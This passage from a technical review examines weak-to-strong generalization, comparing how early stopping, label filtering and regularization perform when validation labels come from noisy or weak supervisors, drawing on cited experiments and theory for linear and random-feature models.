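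EleutherAI ran the closest replication, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It trained the students for up to three epochs and chose the checkpoint by the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one) on weak validation labels. The students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. EleutherAI used clean labels for the final test but did not report how much stopping on clean labels would have helped.

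In EleutherAI's experiments, the confidence loss with w = 0.5 beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the 2023 results, where the loss also did little for models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI tried other changes, including simple classifiers on the student's internal features with varying amounts of regularization, and none helped consistently. Because results differed so much between tasks, the group concluded that weak-to-strong training needs a validation set with a more reliable signal than naive human supervision.

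Other researchers fix the training length in advance. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognize the less harmful of two chatbot replies. They split 12,000 examples equally among training on correct labels, training on weak labels, and testing, with no validation set. In their main experiments, they trained for one epoch to avoid over-fitting. In separate runs with more epochs, the students' accuracy on clean test labels fell towards that of their supervisors. The largest GPT-2 model fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model.

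Yao and colleagues also proved that the student's improvement over the supervisor, measured by a loss closely related to cross-entropy, is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between them. Training to remove the disagreement therefore also removes the room for improvement. In their experiments, extra epochs did make the students' stated probabilities more reliable, because the weak supervisors were better calibrated than the students. A developer who cared about calibration might reasonably train for longer than one who cared only about accuracy. The experiments support short training, but they don't show how to find the right length without clean labels.

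Filtering the weak labels can reduce over-fitting, but it adds another setting to choose, the filter's threshold. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each maths question ten times and used its most common answer as the label. They trained the strong student only on questions where a large enough share of the ten answers agreed. They then had this student answer the discarded questions, and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the original selection plus the student's answers that were consistent enough. Every run lasted two epochs, and they describe no validation set.

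The agreement threshold matters a great deal. The table gives the PGR after the first stage on MATH, a set of competition problems. In each case, a small model supervised a much larger one from the same family.

| Agreement required | Llama 3, 8B to 70B | DeepSeek, 7B to 67B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36% | 66% |
| 30% | 36% | 120% |
| 40% | 64% | 100% |
| 50% | 66% | 76% |
| 60% | 81% | 54% |
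| 70% | 113% | 61% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% |
| 90% | 94% | 7% |
| 100% | −13% | not reported |

The best threshold for Llama 3, 70%, made DeepSeek score slightly lower than with no filter, and the best one for DeepSeek, 30%, did not improve Llama 3. Picking one of DeepSeek's seven thresholds at random would give an average test accuracy of 16.8%, the same as without filtering. On GSM8K, an easier set of school maths problems, every threshold beat the unfiltered baseline for both families, so the choice was less risky.

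Shi and colleagues' main results use the thresholds that scored best on clean test questions. Their full tables show this, and they list automatic threshold selection as an open problem. The main results therefore show what a developer could achieve with clean labels for choosing the threshold. They are also somewhat inflated by chance. The MATH test had 500 questions, and for DeepSeek the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 41 questions, so each question changed PGR by 2.4 points. On a larger test of about 5,000 questions, the best two-stage PGR fell from 127% to 107%, and a different pair of thresholds performed best. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGR to the supervisor's lower score on the larger test.

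A developer may instead have clean labels for a related task. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used such labels to train a small network that predicts from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label is right. For example, they trained it on labelled exam questions and applied it to other multiple-choice tests. They trained students on the most trusted labels, using the same training recipe for every filtering method. Of eight supervisor-student pairings on multiple-choice tests, five gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels, and one gave better results. The chess results were more mixed. A 13-billion-parameter student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

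Uzunoğlu and colleagues say they need labelled source data, and describe an optional way to set the trust threshold with a small labelled sample from the target task. Their experiments show that much of the loss can come from bad training labels, but do not compare stopping rules.

Weak labels can also contain information from the correct answers. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of biological reasoning. Their weak labels came partly from language models that had access to the correct final answer, and partly from checking how often a line of reasoning led to that answer. Such labels may still be wrong about individual steps, but they contain information that a supervisor unable to solve the task would lack.

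Filtering can make weak labels much more accurate, but it tends to keep easy examples. In the multiple-choice experiments, a supervisor that scored only 52.6% on the tests produced filtered training labels that were about 98% correct. In chess, the trust filter favoured puzzles with lower difficulty ratings, and in Shi and colleagues' maths data, stricter filtering lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on a filtered validation set would learn little about its accuracy on hard questions, where a strong student is supposed to surpass its supervisor.

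## When can noisy validation labels be trusted after all?

In the weak-to-strong experiments, stopping on weak labels was much less useful than stopping on clean ones. Research on label noise in general is more favourable to noisy validation. When Toner and Storkey corrupted the labels of image datasets, stopping on equally corrupted validation labels usually gave about as good a classifier as stopping on clean ones. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of error.

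### Errors spread evenly over the wrong answers

Validation on noisy labels works best when the noise is uniform and symmetric, meaning that every label has the same probability η of being wrong and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other c − 1 classes. Let R be a checkpoint's clean error, the share of inputs it misclassifies.

- Where the checkpoint is right, it disagrees with the noisy label whenever that label is wrong, which has probability η.
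- Where the checkpoint is wrong, it agrees with the noisy label only if the label has moved to the same wrong class, which has probability η/(c − 1). Otherwise it disagrees.

Adding the two cases gives

noisy error = (1 − R)η + R(1 − η/(c − 1)) = R(1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η.

Since η and c are the same for every checkpoint, the checkpoint with the lowest clean error also has the lowest noisy error, as long as the factor multiplying R is positive. This requires η to be below (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. Above that limit, the checkpoint with the lowest noisy error has the highest clean error.

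For example, suppose there are ten classes and 60% of the labels are wrong. The factor is 1 − 6/9, or one third. Three checkpoints with clean errors of 18%, 12% and 15% have noisy errors of 66%, 64% and 65%. The second checkpoint still has the lowest error, so the developer picks the right one, even though it seems to fail on nearly two thirds of the validation set. Toner and Storkey checked the formula on handwritten digits with 36% symmetric noise, and the measured accuracies lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

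The noise does make checkpoints harder to tell apart, since a three-point difference in clean error shrinks to one point in noisy error. When clean error is 15%, measuring it to a given precision takes about sixteen times as many noisy labels as clean ones. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) show in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that, with 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is a 99% chance that a classifier's accuracy on the noisy distribution is no more than 4.8 points below its measured value. They conclude that even a small noisy validation set is reliable. In the example above, however, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 14.4 points of clean accuracy, and the bound applies to one classifier chosen in advance, not to the best of many checkpoints.

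### Errors that favour particular answers

Toner and Storkey proved that uniform symmetric noise below this limit is the only kind that guarantees the right choice for every dataset and every set of models. They consider one input at a time. If the true answer is certainly "cat", then "dog" and "horse" are equally wrong, but they get the same noisy score only if both are equally common as noisy labels. Since this applies to every class, all the wrong labels must have the same probability. The error rate must also be the same at every input, because otherwise a model could score better by being right where the labels are most reliable.

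Suppose half the true answers in a yes-or-no task are "yes", and the labellers randomly mislabel 40% of the true "yes" cases and 10% of the true "no" cases. This noise is class-preserving because the correct label is still the more likely one for every input.

| Checkpoint | Right on true "yes" | Right on true "no" | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 90% | 67% |
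| B | 70% | 100% | 85% | 72% |

Checkpoint B has the higher noisy accuracy because its mistakes go in the same direction as the labellers'. A developer who knows the two error rates can correct for this. The rates form a noise-transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j. Multiplying the inverse of T by the ordinary losses for each class gives a corrected loss for each noisy label. In this example, the correction replaces the usual charge of 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement with the following charges:

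| | Noisy label "yes" | Noisy label "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint answers "yes" | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Checkpoint answers "no" | 1.8 | −0.2 |

If the true answer and the checkpoint's answer are both "yes", the average charge is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, which is correct. The other three cases also average to the correct 0 or 1, so the corrected error rates are 10% for A and 15% for B. Toner and Storkey describe this method, called backward correction, as a way to stop early without clean validation labels when the true matrix is known. They note that it is only as good as the estimate of the matrix and works less well if the error rates vary between inputs.

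Without the matrix, noisy accuracy can still be a sound guide under weaker conditions. One is that the candidates include a Bayes-optimal model, which gives the most likely true answer for every input. Under class-preserving noise, no other model has a higher noisy accuracy. In the example above, a perfect checkpoint would score 75%, higher than both A and B.

Chen and colleagues also bound the clean error of models close to this maximum, if the error rates depend only on the true class and a perfect classifier is possible. The clean error is then at most the shortfall in noisy accuracy divided by the smallest margin between the probability of the correct label and that of any wrong one. Checkpoint B is 3 points below the maximum and the smallest margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its clean error is at most 15%, which equals its true error. The bound is weak for models far from the maximum. Checkpoint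 A is 8 points below it, so its bound is 40%, although its true error is 10%.

Another sufficient condition is that the models' mistakes are unrelated to where the labels are worst. Suppose wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes but the error rate η(x) varies with the input x, with an average of η. Toner and Storkey show that

noisy error = R(1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η + (c/(c − 1)) · Cov(correct, η(x)),

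where "correct" is 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong. If the covariance is zero for every candidate, the ranking is again unchanged. Toner and Storkey doubted that this would happen in practice, since the models learn from data with the same noise. Their worst-case bounds were not encouraging either. With 40% pairwise noise, where each class has one particular wrong label, and a best noisy accuracy of 50%, the chosen model could be as much as 33 points less accurate than the best one.

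### Experiments with artificial noise

The results were much better than these bounds. For each of ten image datasets, Toner and Storkey corrupted the training and validation labels in the same way and kept the test labels clean. Four datasets had symmetric noise, four had noise that made particular mislabellings more likely, such as trucks labelled as cars, and two had noise that also depended on the image. They trained networks with each of six loss functions, using a patience of ten epochs.

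Early stopping on noisy validation labels matched early stopping on clean ones in 93% of the 60 settings and beat training to the end in 75%. For digits with 80% symmetric label noise and ordinary cross-entropy, the final accuracy was 88.4% when stopping on noisy labels, 88.3% when stopping on clean labels, and 34.2% without early stopping.

The 93% figure depends on a loose definition of a match. A setting counted as a match if noisy stopping did at least as well as clean stopping on average, or if their uncertainty ranges over three runs overlapped. In one setting on handwritten letters, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%, but the ranges overlapped because the noisy result varied by 28 points either way. Measurement error could matter even with symmetric noise, as on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 60% noise and cross-entropy, where noisy stopping reached 59.5% and clean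 stopping 63.7%.

Noisy stopping can also match clean stopping when both stop too early. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end beat both with all six losses. With one loss designed for noisy labels, accuracy was 86.3% after training to the end, 82.5% with noisy stopping and 82.1% with clean stopping. The patience of ten epochs was probably too short. Toner and Storkey warn that accuracy can fall and later rise again, so a short patience may miss the higher peak.

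They also raised the noise rate gradually on two datasets. Early stopping with noisy validation labels gave nearly the same accuracy as with clean ones until the noise was no longer class-preserving, and the accuracies diverged immediately afterwards. This happened at a noise rate of 33% for digits with asymmetric noise and 90% for clothing images with symmetric noise.

However, class-preserving noise is not enough to make noisy validation labels reliable for every kind of model. Toner and Storkey trained decision trees of increasing depth on an artificial three-class dataset with 42% pairwise noise. The depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below the best. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

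Toner and Storkey explain this difference by looking at which wrong answers a model gives. Suppose the noisy label is correct 60% of the time, a common wrong answer 35% of the time and a rare wrong answer 5% of the time. Two classifiers are both right on 60% of inputs. If one gives the common wrong answer on all the other inputs, its noisy accuracy is 50%. If the other gives the rare one, its noisy accuracy is only 38%. Noisy validation can therefore mislead if training replaces rare mistakes with common ones. In two of their networks, the shares of the different wrong answers fell together and then rose together. On a three-digit task, the shares reached their lowest points at epochs 5 and 6. Under some simplifying assumptions about the noise, Toner and Storkey proved that noisy and clean accuracy peak together when all the shares reach their lowest points at the same epoch.

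A student model trained on a weak supervisor's labels may not behave this way, because it can still be correcting its own mistakes while it learns the supervisor's.

### Human and clinical labels

Artificial noise is easy to control but may not resemble real mistakes. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) compared noisy and clean validation on relabelled image datasets. Human annotators labelled CIFAR-10H and the CIFAR-N datasets, and the "worst" versions use an incorrect annotation for every image that has one. A group of pretrained neural networks labelled ImageNet-PI. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training.

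| Dataset | Labels that are correct | Noisy validation | Clean validation | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, worst | 35.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 59.8% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.8% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet-PI, high noise | 16.2% | 47.7% | 48.3% | 47.7% |

Choosing the epoch and other settings on noisy rather than clean labels lowered performance by less than a point on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10H, noisy validation even did slightly better, though the difference is within the variation between runs. It probably worked there because the wrong labels were spread over nine classes, so the correct label could still be the most common among similar images.

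Noisy validation reduced performance more for some other training methods on CIFAR-10H. Two methods that use information about the annotators during training reached 64.9% and 64.0% with noisy validation, compared with 67.7% and 70.6% with clean validation. Self-distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an earlier copy, reached 47.9% with noisy validation and 53.4% with clean validation. A developer who compared methods by noisy validation alone could underestimate some of them.

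Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods for learning from noisy labels, plus ordinary cross-entropy, on seven medical datasets. They reported the test accuracy of the best epoch, of the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy, and of the last few epochs on average. These are the results for cross-entropy on some of the datasets:

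| Dataset and noise | Best epoch | Chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 50% symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Tissue slides, 50% image-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Tissue slides, 90% image-dependent | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Eye photographs, labelled by community health workers | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Chest X-rays, labels extracted from written reports | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

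To create the image-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on clean data and drew each wrong label from its probabilities for the incorrect classes. This made the confusions realistic, but they picked which labels to change at random. At a 50% noise rate, the checkpoint chosen by noisy validation was almost as good as the best one. But even the best checkpoint was 17 points worse than under symmetric noise at the same rate, so most of the harm came from the training labels, and no choice of checkpoint could undo it. At 90%, noisy validation did worse than keeping the last epochs, but no checkpoint was useful.

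The chest X-rays are probably the closest of these cases to a single weak supervisor. An automatic system extracted the labels from radiology reports, and Ma and colleagues followed standard practice in counting "uncertain" findings as negative. The radiologists who labelled the test set counted uncertain but likely findings as positive, so the noisy labels contain a repeatable error. The chosen checkpoint scored 8.8 points below the best epoch and 2.8 points below the last epochs, although the 2.8-point difference is within the variation between runs. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the best epoch's score is slightly inflated.

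Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, studied how to choose the number of epochs together with other settings, such as learning rate, weight decay and dropout, when all the labels come from crowdworkers. They tested 13 training methods on 35 versions of five datasets of music, photographs and text. For each method and version, they tried 50 combinations of settings, scored them by five-fold cross-validation on the crowd's labels, and tested the chosen combination on clean labels.

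Choosing settings with noisy validation labels clearly beat using the defaults. Clean validation labels ranked best overall, but their lead was fairly small. A simple majority vote among the workers helped, and ranking the combinations of settings by several noisy scores, then averaging the ranks, was more robust. The defaults did poorly even when Herde and colleagues had first tuned the general settings for each dataset, using clean labels and an ordinary classifier.

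These results are ranks averaged over very different datasets, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by validating on noisy labels. They also mix cases where noisy validation should work with cases where it shouldn't. In one version of the movie-review data, 63% of the labels are wrong on a two-class task, so a classifier that was always wrong would score higher on the noisy labels than one that was always right. Herde and colleagues caution that systematic noise can still cause problems, and cite earlier work by Inouye and others in which ordinary validation was misleading when errors were concentrated in particular regions of the data.

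Even when noisy validation labels identify the best checkpoint, a different training method may produce a better model. Corn and Weinshall (2026) report in *VISTA* that validation accuracy closely tracks test accuracy under label noise. But on CIFAR-100 with human labeling errors, ordinary early stopping reached 54.5% accuracy, while their method, which also trains the network on its own earlier predictions, reached 63.9%.

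### Why one fixed supervisor is different

Most of these experiments have some randomness in the labels, so two similar images can have different labels, and the correct one is often the more common. A fixed supervisor always gives the same label to the same input, so wherever it errs, the most likely noisy label is wrong and the noise is not class-preserving. This is true even if the supervisor is wrong on only 5% of inputs. This conclusion follows from the definition of class-preserving noise, not from an experiment. Toner and Storkey did use a linear classifier's mistakes as noise on one dataset, but applied them to a random share of the examples.

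Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the correct label is the most common one in each class and that, within a class, errors do not depend on the input. A supervisor with systematic error violates the second assumption, but a table of its average errors can hide this. For example, a supervisor that is right on 80% of the true "yes" cases and 80% of the true "no" cases meets the first assumption whether or not its errors depend on the input.

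A student that copies a fixed supervisor is right exactly where the labels are right. This makes the covariance in the formula negative, which lowers the student's noisy error, just as the overlap did for squared loss.

Correction by an average transition matrix fails for the same reason. Suppose a fixed supervisor has the error rates from the earlier example, 40% on true "yes" cases and 10% on true "no" cases, and the developer knows them. A perfect student correctly gets a corrected error of 0%. A student that copies every label gets a corrected loss of −0.8 on the 35% of inputs labelled "yes" and −0.2 on the rest, so its corrected error is −41%, although its true error is 25%. The impossible negative value might alert the developer, but choosing the lowest score would select the student that copies the labels. A separate matrix for each input would not help either, because a fixed supervisor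 would give an input the same label whichever answer were true. Every row of that matrix is therefore identical, and the matrix has no inverse.

Soft labels, which give a probability instead of a single answer, do not fix this. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 where the answer is "no", labels drawn from that probability would still mostly be "yes", and the student with the lowest weak cross-entropy would also give "yes" a probability of 0.8. Even a well-calibrated supervisor makes these errors. Among 1,000 inputs for which it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, about 200 have the true answer "no", and the most likely label is wrong for each of those.

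Weak validation can still be useful despite the deduction, because a particular student may be unable to learn to predict all of the supervisor's errors. Some errors may depend on details that the student does not use or cannot learn from the available data. If the correct label is still the most common one among inputs that the student cannot distinguish, the errors act like random ones. This would help explain why stopping on weak labels had some benefit in the weak-to-strong experiments.

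### Many annotators with partly independent errors

Labels from several people or models fall between random noise and a single fixed supervisor. Some mistakes are particular to one annotator, while others are common because the question is misleading. Suppose 80% of the questions in a yes-or-no task are easy, and each annotator independently gets 10% of those wrong. The other 20% are trick questions. One student answers everything correctly, and another gets every trick question wrong and the rest right, so their clean accuracies are 100% and 80%.

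| Annotators wrong on a trick question | Validation label | Score of the correct student | Score of the student wrong on trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | One annotator | 84% | 80% |
| 40% | Majority of five | 93% | 86% |
| 70% | One annotator | 78% | 86% |
| 70% | Majority of five | 83% | 96% |

Adding annotators removes independent errors, but it also makes a shared mistake look more certain. If 40% of annotators miss a trick question, the noise is class-preserving (the correct label is still the most common), and a majority vote makes the correct student's lead clearer. If 70% miss it, the wrong student scores higher, and adding annotators increases its lead from 8 points to 13.

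The crowd labels that Herde and colleagues used suggest that real annotators share some of their errors. In the movie-review data, 20.9% of individual labels were wrong. With an average of 5.5 labels per sentence, a majority vote would be wrong on about 6.5% of sentences if errors were independent, but it was wrong on 11.0%. The vote still removed almost half of the errors, so it is a considerably better validation label than one worker's answer. However, it would not help a developer detect a student that had learned to make the remaining mistakes.

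A group of weak models could supply labels in the same way. The ImageNet-PI result, where noisy validation reduced performance by only 0.6 points, is encouraging because the labels came from networks with different designs. But Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues drew each label at random from a network's probabilities, which added errors that a student could not predict. If every network instead gave its top answer, mistakes shared by most of them would appear consistently in the training and validation labels.

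## What determines the best stopping time and regularization strength?

Anyone choosing the stopping time or penalty has to find the setting with the lowest clean risk without measuring clean risk. In some simple models, where the student is linear or has two layers, researchers can calculate the clean risk at every setting. The numbers don't carry over to language models, but these calculations show which facts about the supervisor, the student and the task change the best setting.

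### When the supervisor's own penalty was too small

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a supervisor and a student that are both linear models trained with ridge regression. The supervisor trains on n examples, each with d independent features and a label equal to the truth plus random noise of variance σ². The student then trains on new inputs labelled with the supervisor's predictions.

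The best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n. Moniri and Hassani proved that if the supervisor's penalty is at least this large, the student cannot outperform the supervisor at any penalty. If the supervisor's penalty is smaller, the supervisor fits too much of the noise in its training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can reduce that noise.

For example, suppose there are 500 features, 2,000 training examples and a noise variance of 1, so the threshold is 0.25. Let the squared length of the true weights be 1. A supervisor with no penalty then has a clean risk of 1/3. If the student has unlimited inputs, a penalty of α divides each of the supervisor's weights by 1 + α, which gives

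student's clean risk = (α² + 1/3) / (1 + α)².

The student's clean risk falls from 0.333 with no penalty to 0.25 at α = 1/3, then rises back to 0.333 at α = 1. Any larger penalty makes the student worse than its supervisor. A supervisor with the right penalty would have had a clean risk of 0.236, so the student's penalty can offset most, but not all, of the harm from the supervisor's bad tuning.

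A weak validation set would miss this gain entirely, because it again favours having no penalty.

A student with fewer examples than features cannot learn everything in the supervisor's predictions. It can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was far enough below the threshold and its own penalty lies between two limits. If the student in the example had 416 inputs instead of unlimited ones, it could not outperform even an unregularized supervisor, whatever penalty it used. A rule for choosing α would therefore depend on the noise in the supervisor's training labels, the number of those labels, and how strongly the supervisor was regularized, none of which can be looked up for a human supervisor.

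Pretraining can help the student beat even a well-tuned supervisor. Moniri and Hassani represent pretraining as a lighter penalty along one direction in weight space. If that direction is close enough to the true weights, the penalty removes more of the supervisor's error than of the true signal. In their simulations with an optimally tuned supervisor, the student beat the supervisor over a range of penalties when the direction was well aligned, but at no penalty when it was poorly aligned.

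Moniri and Hassani also studied two-layer networks whose internal features change during training. The target has an easy part, which the supervisor can learn, and a hard part, which the student already knows from pretraining. A single step of gradient descent on the weak labels teaches the student something about the easy part without erasing its knowledge of the hard part. They note that too much training on these labels could make the student forget the hard part. In that case, the best stopping time also depends on how quickly training overwrites that knowledge.

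In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) proved that if a supervisor's penalty is too large, a student trained to match the supervisor can have an error that stays above a fixed level, however much data the supervisor had and whatever penalty the student uses. For example, if the supervisor's penalty has halved some component of the truth, the student's penalty can only shrink that component further. They propose instead training the supervisor's model to predict the student's errors, using those predictions to correct the student, and repeating. In their setting, the error then falls at the best possible rate as data increases. However, this method requires examples labelled with the truth plus random noise, which a developer with only a biased supervisor doesn't have.

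### How the best stopping time depends on the target

A student can beat its supervisor without pretraining, just because it is larger. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed this for random-feature networks, which have two layers and train only the second, leaving the first fixed at random values. Their supervisor has few units and trains on unlimited clean data, so all its error comes from its small size. A much wider student starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's predictions.

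This student would become a copy of its supervisor if it trained forever, so it needs early stopping to do better. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that if the target has a mean square of 1, the student's clean risk is at least the square of the supervisor's. For example, a supervisor with a clean risk of 0.1 cannot produce a student with a clean risk below 0.01.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the student's clean risk at every stopping time in the same setting. The paper splits the target into components of increasing complexity, called degrees. Degree one is linear in the input, degree two involves products of two input coordinates, and so on. With d input coordinates, the student needs a training time of roughly d^(k+1) to learn degree k. A supervisor with d^m units can learn degrees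 below m, and its errors concentrate around degree m. The student should therefore train long enough to learn the target, but stop before it learns the degrees that contain most of the supervisor's errors.

The table applies their results to a supervisor with d⁵ units and two possible targets. It shows how the clean risk shrinks as d grows, ignoring constant factors. (The networks they study have no components of odd degree above one.)

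| Model | Clean risk, degree-two target | Clean risk, degree-four target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | d⁻³ | d⁻¹ |
| Student stopped after degree one | about 1 | about 1 |
| Student stopped after degree two | d⁻⁶ | about 1 |
| Student stopped after degree four | d⁻⁵ | d⁻² |
| Student stopped after degree six | d⁻³ | d⁻¹ |

The best stopping time for the degree-two target is far too early for the degree-four target, because the student has learned almost nothing useful about it by then. The supervisor and student have the same design in both cases, so knowing their design is not enough to choose the stopping time.

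Some targets have parts that require different stopping times. Suppose the target is mostly of degree two, but about d⁻⁵ of its mean square is of degree four. If training stops after degree two, the missing degree-four part leaves a clean risk of about d⁻⁵. If training continues through degree four, the student copies enough of the supervisor's errors that its clean risk is still about d⁻⁵. Oliveira and Paquette proved that no stopping time achieves a lower order of clean risk, although the limit of Medvedev and colleagues would allow d⁻⁶. The student still does much better than its supervisor, whose clean risk is about d⁻³.

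No stopping time helps much with a part of the target that the supervisor could not learn. Suppose the supervisor has only d³ units and the degree-four part makes up about 1/d of the target. The supervisor learns the degree-two part and misses the rest, so its clean risk is about 1/d. This risk is small when d is large, but the student can reduce it only by a constant factor, because the weak labels contain almost no information about the missing part. A pretrained student might already have learned that part, but the students in this model start from zero.

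Oliveira and Paquette derive these results from an approximation that they expect to become exact as d grows. It closely matched their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 coordinates.

Dataset size and initial step size also affect which components a student learns. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analysed linear models that see each of N examples once, with a step size that starts at η and shrinks on a fixed schedule. In their bound, the model learns the components whose rate λ is above roughly 2 ln(N) log₂(N)/(ηN). With η = 0.1, this cutoff is 0.24 for 10,000 examples and 0.14 for 20,000, so the model trained on more examples also learns components with smaller λ. A developer who always trains for one epoch therefore effectively stops later when the dataset grows. Raising the initial step size also lowers the cutoff.

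### What the student gains if the supervisor has more clean data

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how quickly the student's clean risk falls as the supervisor trains on more clean examples. In their model, the student's and supervisor's clean risks both shrink as a power of n, the number of those examples. For instance, if a clean risk shrinks as n^(−2/3), ten times as much data makes it about 4.6 times smaller.

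They found that the student and the supervisor have the same best exponent. A student trained only on weak labels therefore cannot improve on the exponent of an optimally tuned supervisor. But it can reach the best exponent when the supervisor is badly tuned, even if the supervisor fits so much noise that more data does not reduce its clean risk.

This is compatible with the gains Medvedev and colleagues found. Their supervisor has unlimited clean data but too few units, whereas an optimally tuned supervisor in the newer model has enough units for its data.

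When the supervisor fits too much noise, the student needs the right penalty to reach the best exponent, and that penalty depends on the target. Suppose the strength of the kth component in the model's features falls as 1/k², and the student gets n inputs, as many as the supervisor had clean examples. If the square of the target's kth coefficient falls as 1/k³, the best penalty per example shrinks as n^(−2/3). If it falls as 1/k⁵, more of the target lies in the strong components, and the best penalty shrinks only as n^(−2/5). With n = 10,000, these penalties are about 0.002 and 0.025, ignoring constant factors. A developer would have to tell the two targets apart using labels in which the supervisor's noise may be larger than the weak components.

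### Why more weak labels can make early stopping necessary

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found that whether the same student needs early stopping depends on how many weak labels it has. They made artificial images of three patches each, one containing noise and two containing signals of the image's class. Some signals are easy for a linear supervisor to learn. Others are hard because a pattern and its negative both indicate the same class, so their contributions cancel out in a linear model.

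In the simulations, 40% of images had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones, and 30% had one of each. The supervisor had to guess on the images with only hard signals, and its overall accuracy was 85.1%. The student, a two-layer network, could learn the hard signals from the mixed images, which the supervisor mostly labelled correctly because of the easy signal.

With 75 weak labels, the student fitted all of them and ended up about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000, it was more accurate than the supervisor at the end of training. With 20,000, it was almost perfect on new images early in training, when it still disagreed with the supervisor's wrong labels, but its accuracy fell as training continued. Early stopping was therefore essential with 20,000 labels but not with 2,000.

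Oh and colleagues attribute this to what the student learns first. With little data, it fits the labels mostly by memorizing each image's noise patch, which has little effect on its predictions for other images. With enough data, it also learns the hard signals while it memorizes the noise. With abundant data, it learns the signals before it memorizes the noise. The student then already fits the correctly labelled images, so they have little further effect on the weights, and the wrongly labelled ones start to reverse what it has learned about the hard signals. They proved that a good early stopping time exists when data is abundant, but showed the later fall in accuracy only in experiments.

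When data is scarce, whether the fully trained student beats its supervisor depends on the quantity

n · p² · h⁴ / (σ⁴ · d),

where n is now the number of weak labels, p the share of mixed images, h the length of the hard signal, σ the size of the noise in each dimension, and d the number of dimensions in a patch. If it is large enough, the student wins, and if it is too small, the student keeps a substantial error. It is about 0.5 for the run with 75 labels and 13.5 for the run with 2,000. A developer knows n and d, but usually could not measure p or h without knowing which images the supervisor misunderstands.

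Oh and colleagues also ran an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, dimming some digits to make them hard to recognize. Every student trained for 300 epochs.

| Number of weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The student's advantage first grows with more labels and then shrinks, as the theory suggests. The evidence is weak, though, because the student's accuracy typically varied by one to four points between runs.

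### When fitting random labels does no harm

With random label errors, some networks do best if they train until they have fitted every label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 7,000 photographs, of which 1,400 (20%) showed cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. As the smaller and shallower networks memorized the cars, their accuracy on new photographs of cats and dogs eventually fell. The larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label, and hardly got worse afterwards. The same thing happened when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, and when the training method was closer to standard practice.

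To explain how this is possible, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a kernel method with two parts. A linear part of strength a learns the rule that most labels follow, and a nonlinear part of strength b provides the capacity to memorize individual examples. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

a/b > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

The threshold on the right is 1.03 when 10% of labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.55 at 40%, so early stopping helps more kernels as the noise increases. The number of training examples does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how much early stopping helps.

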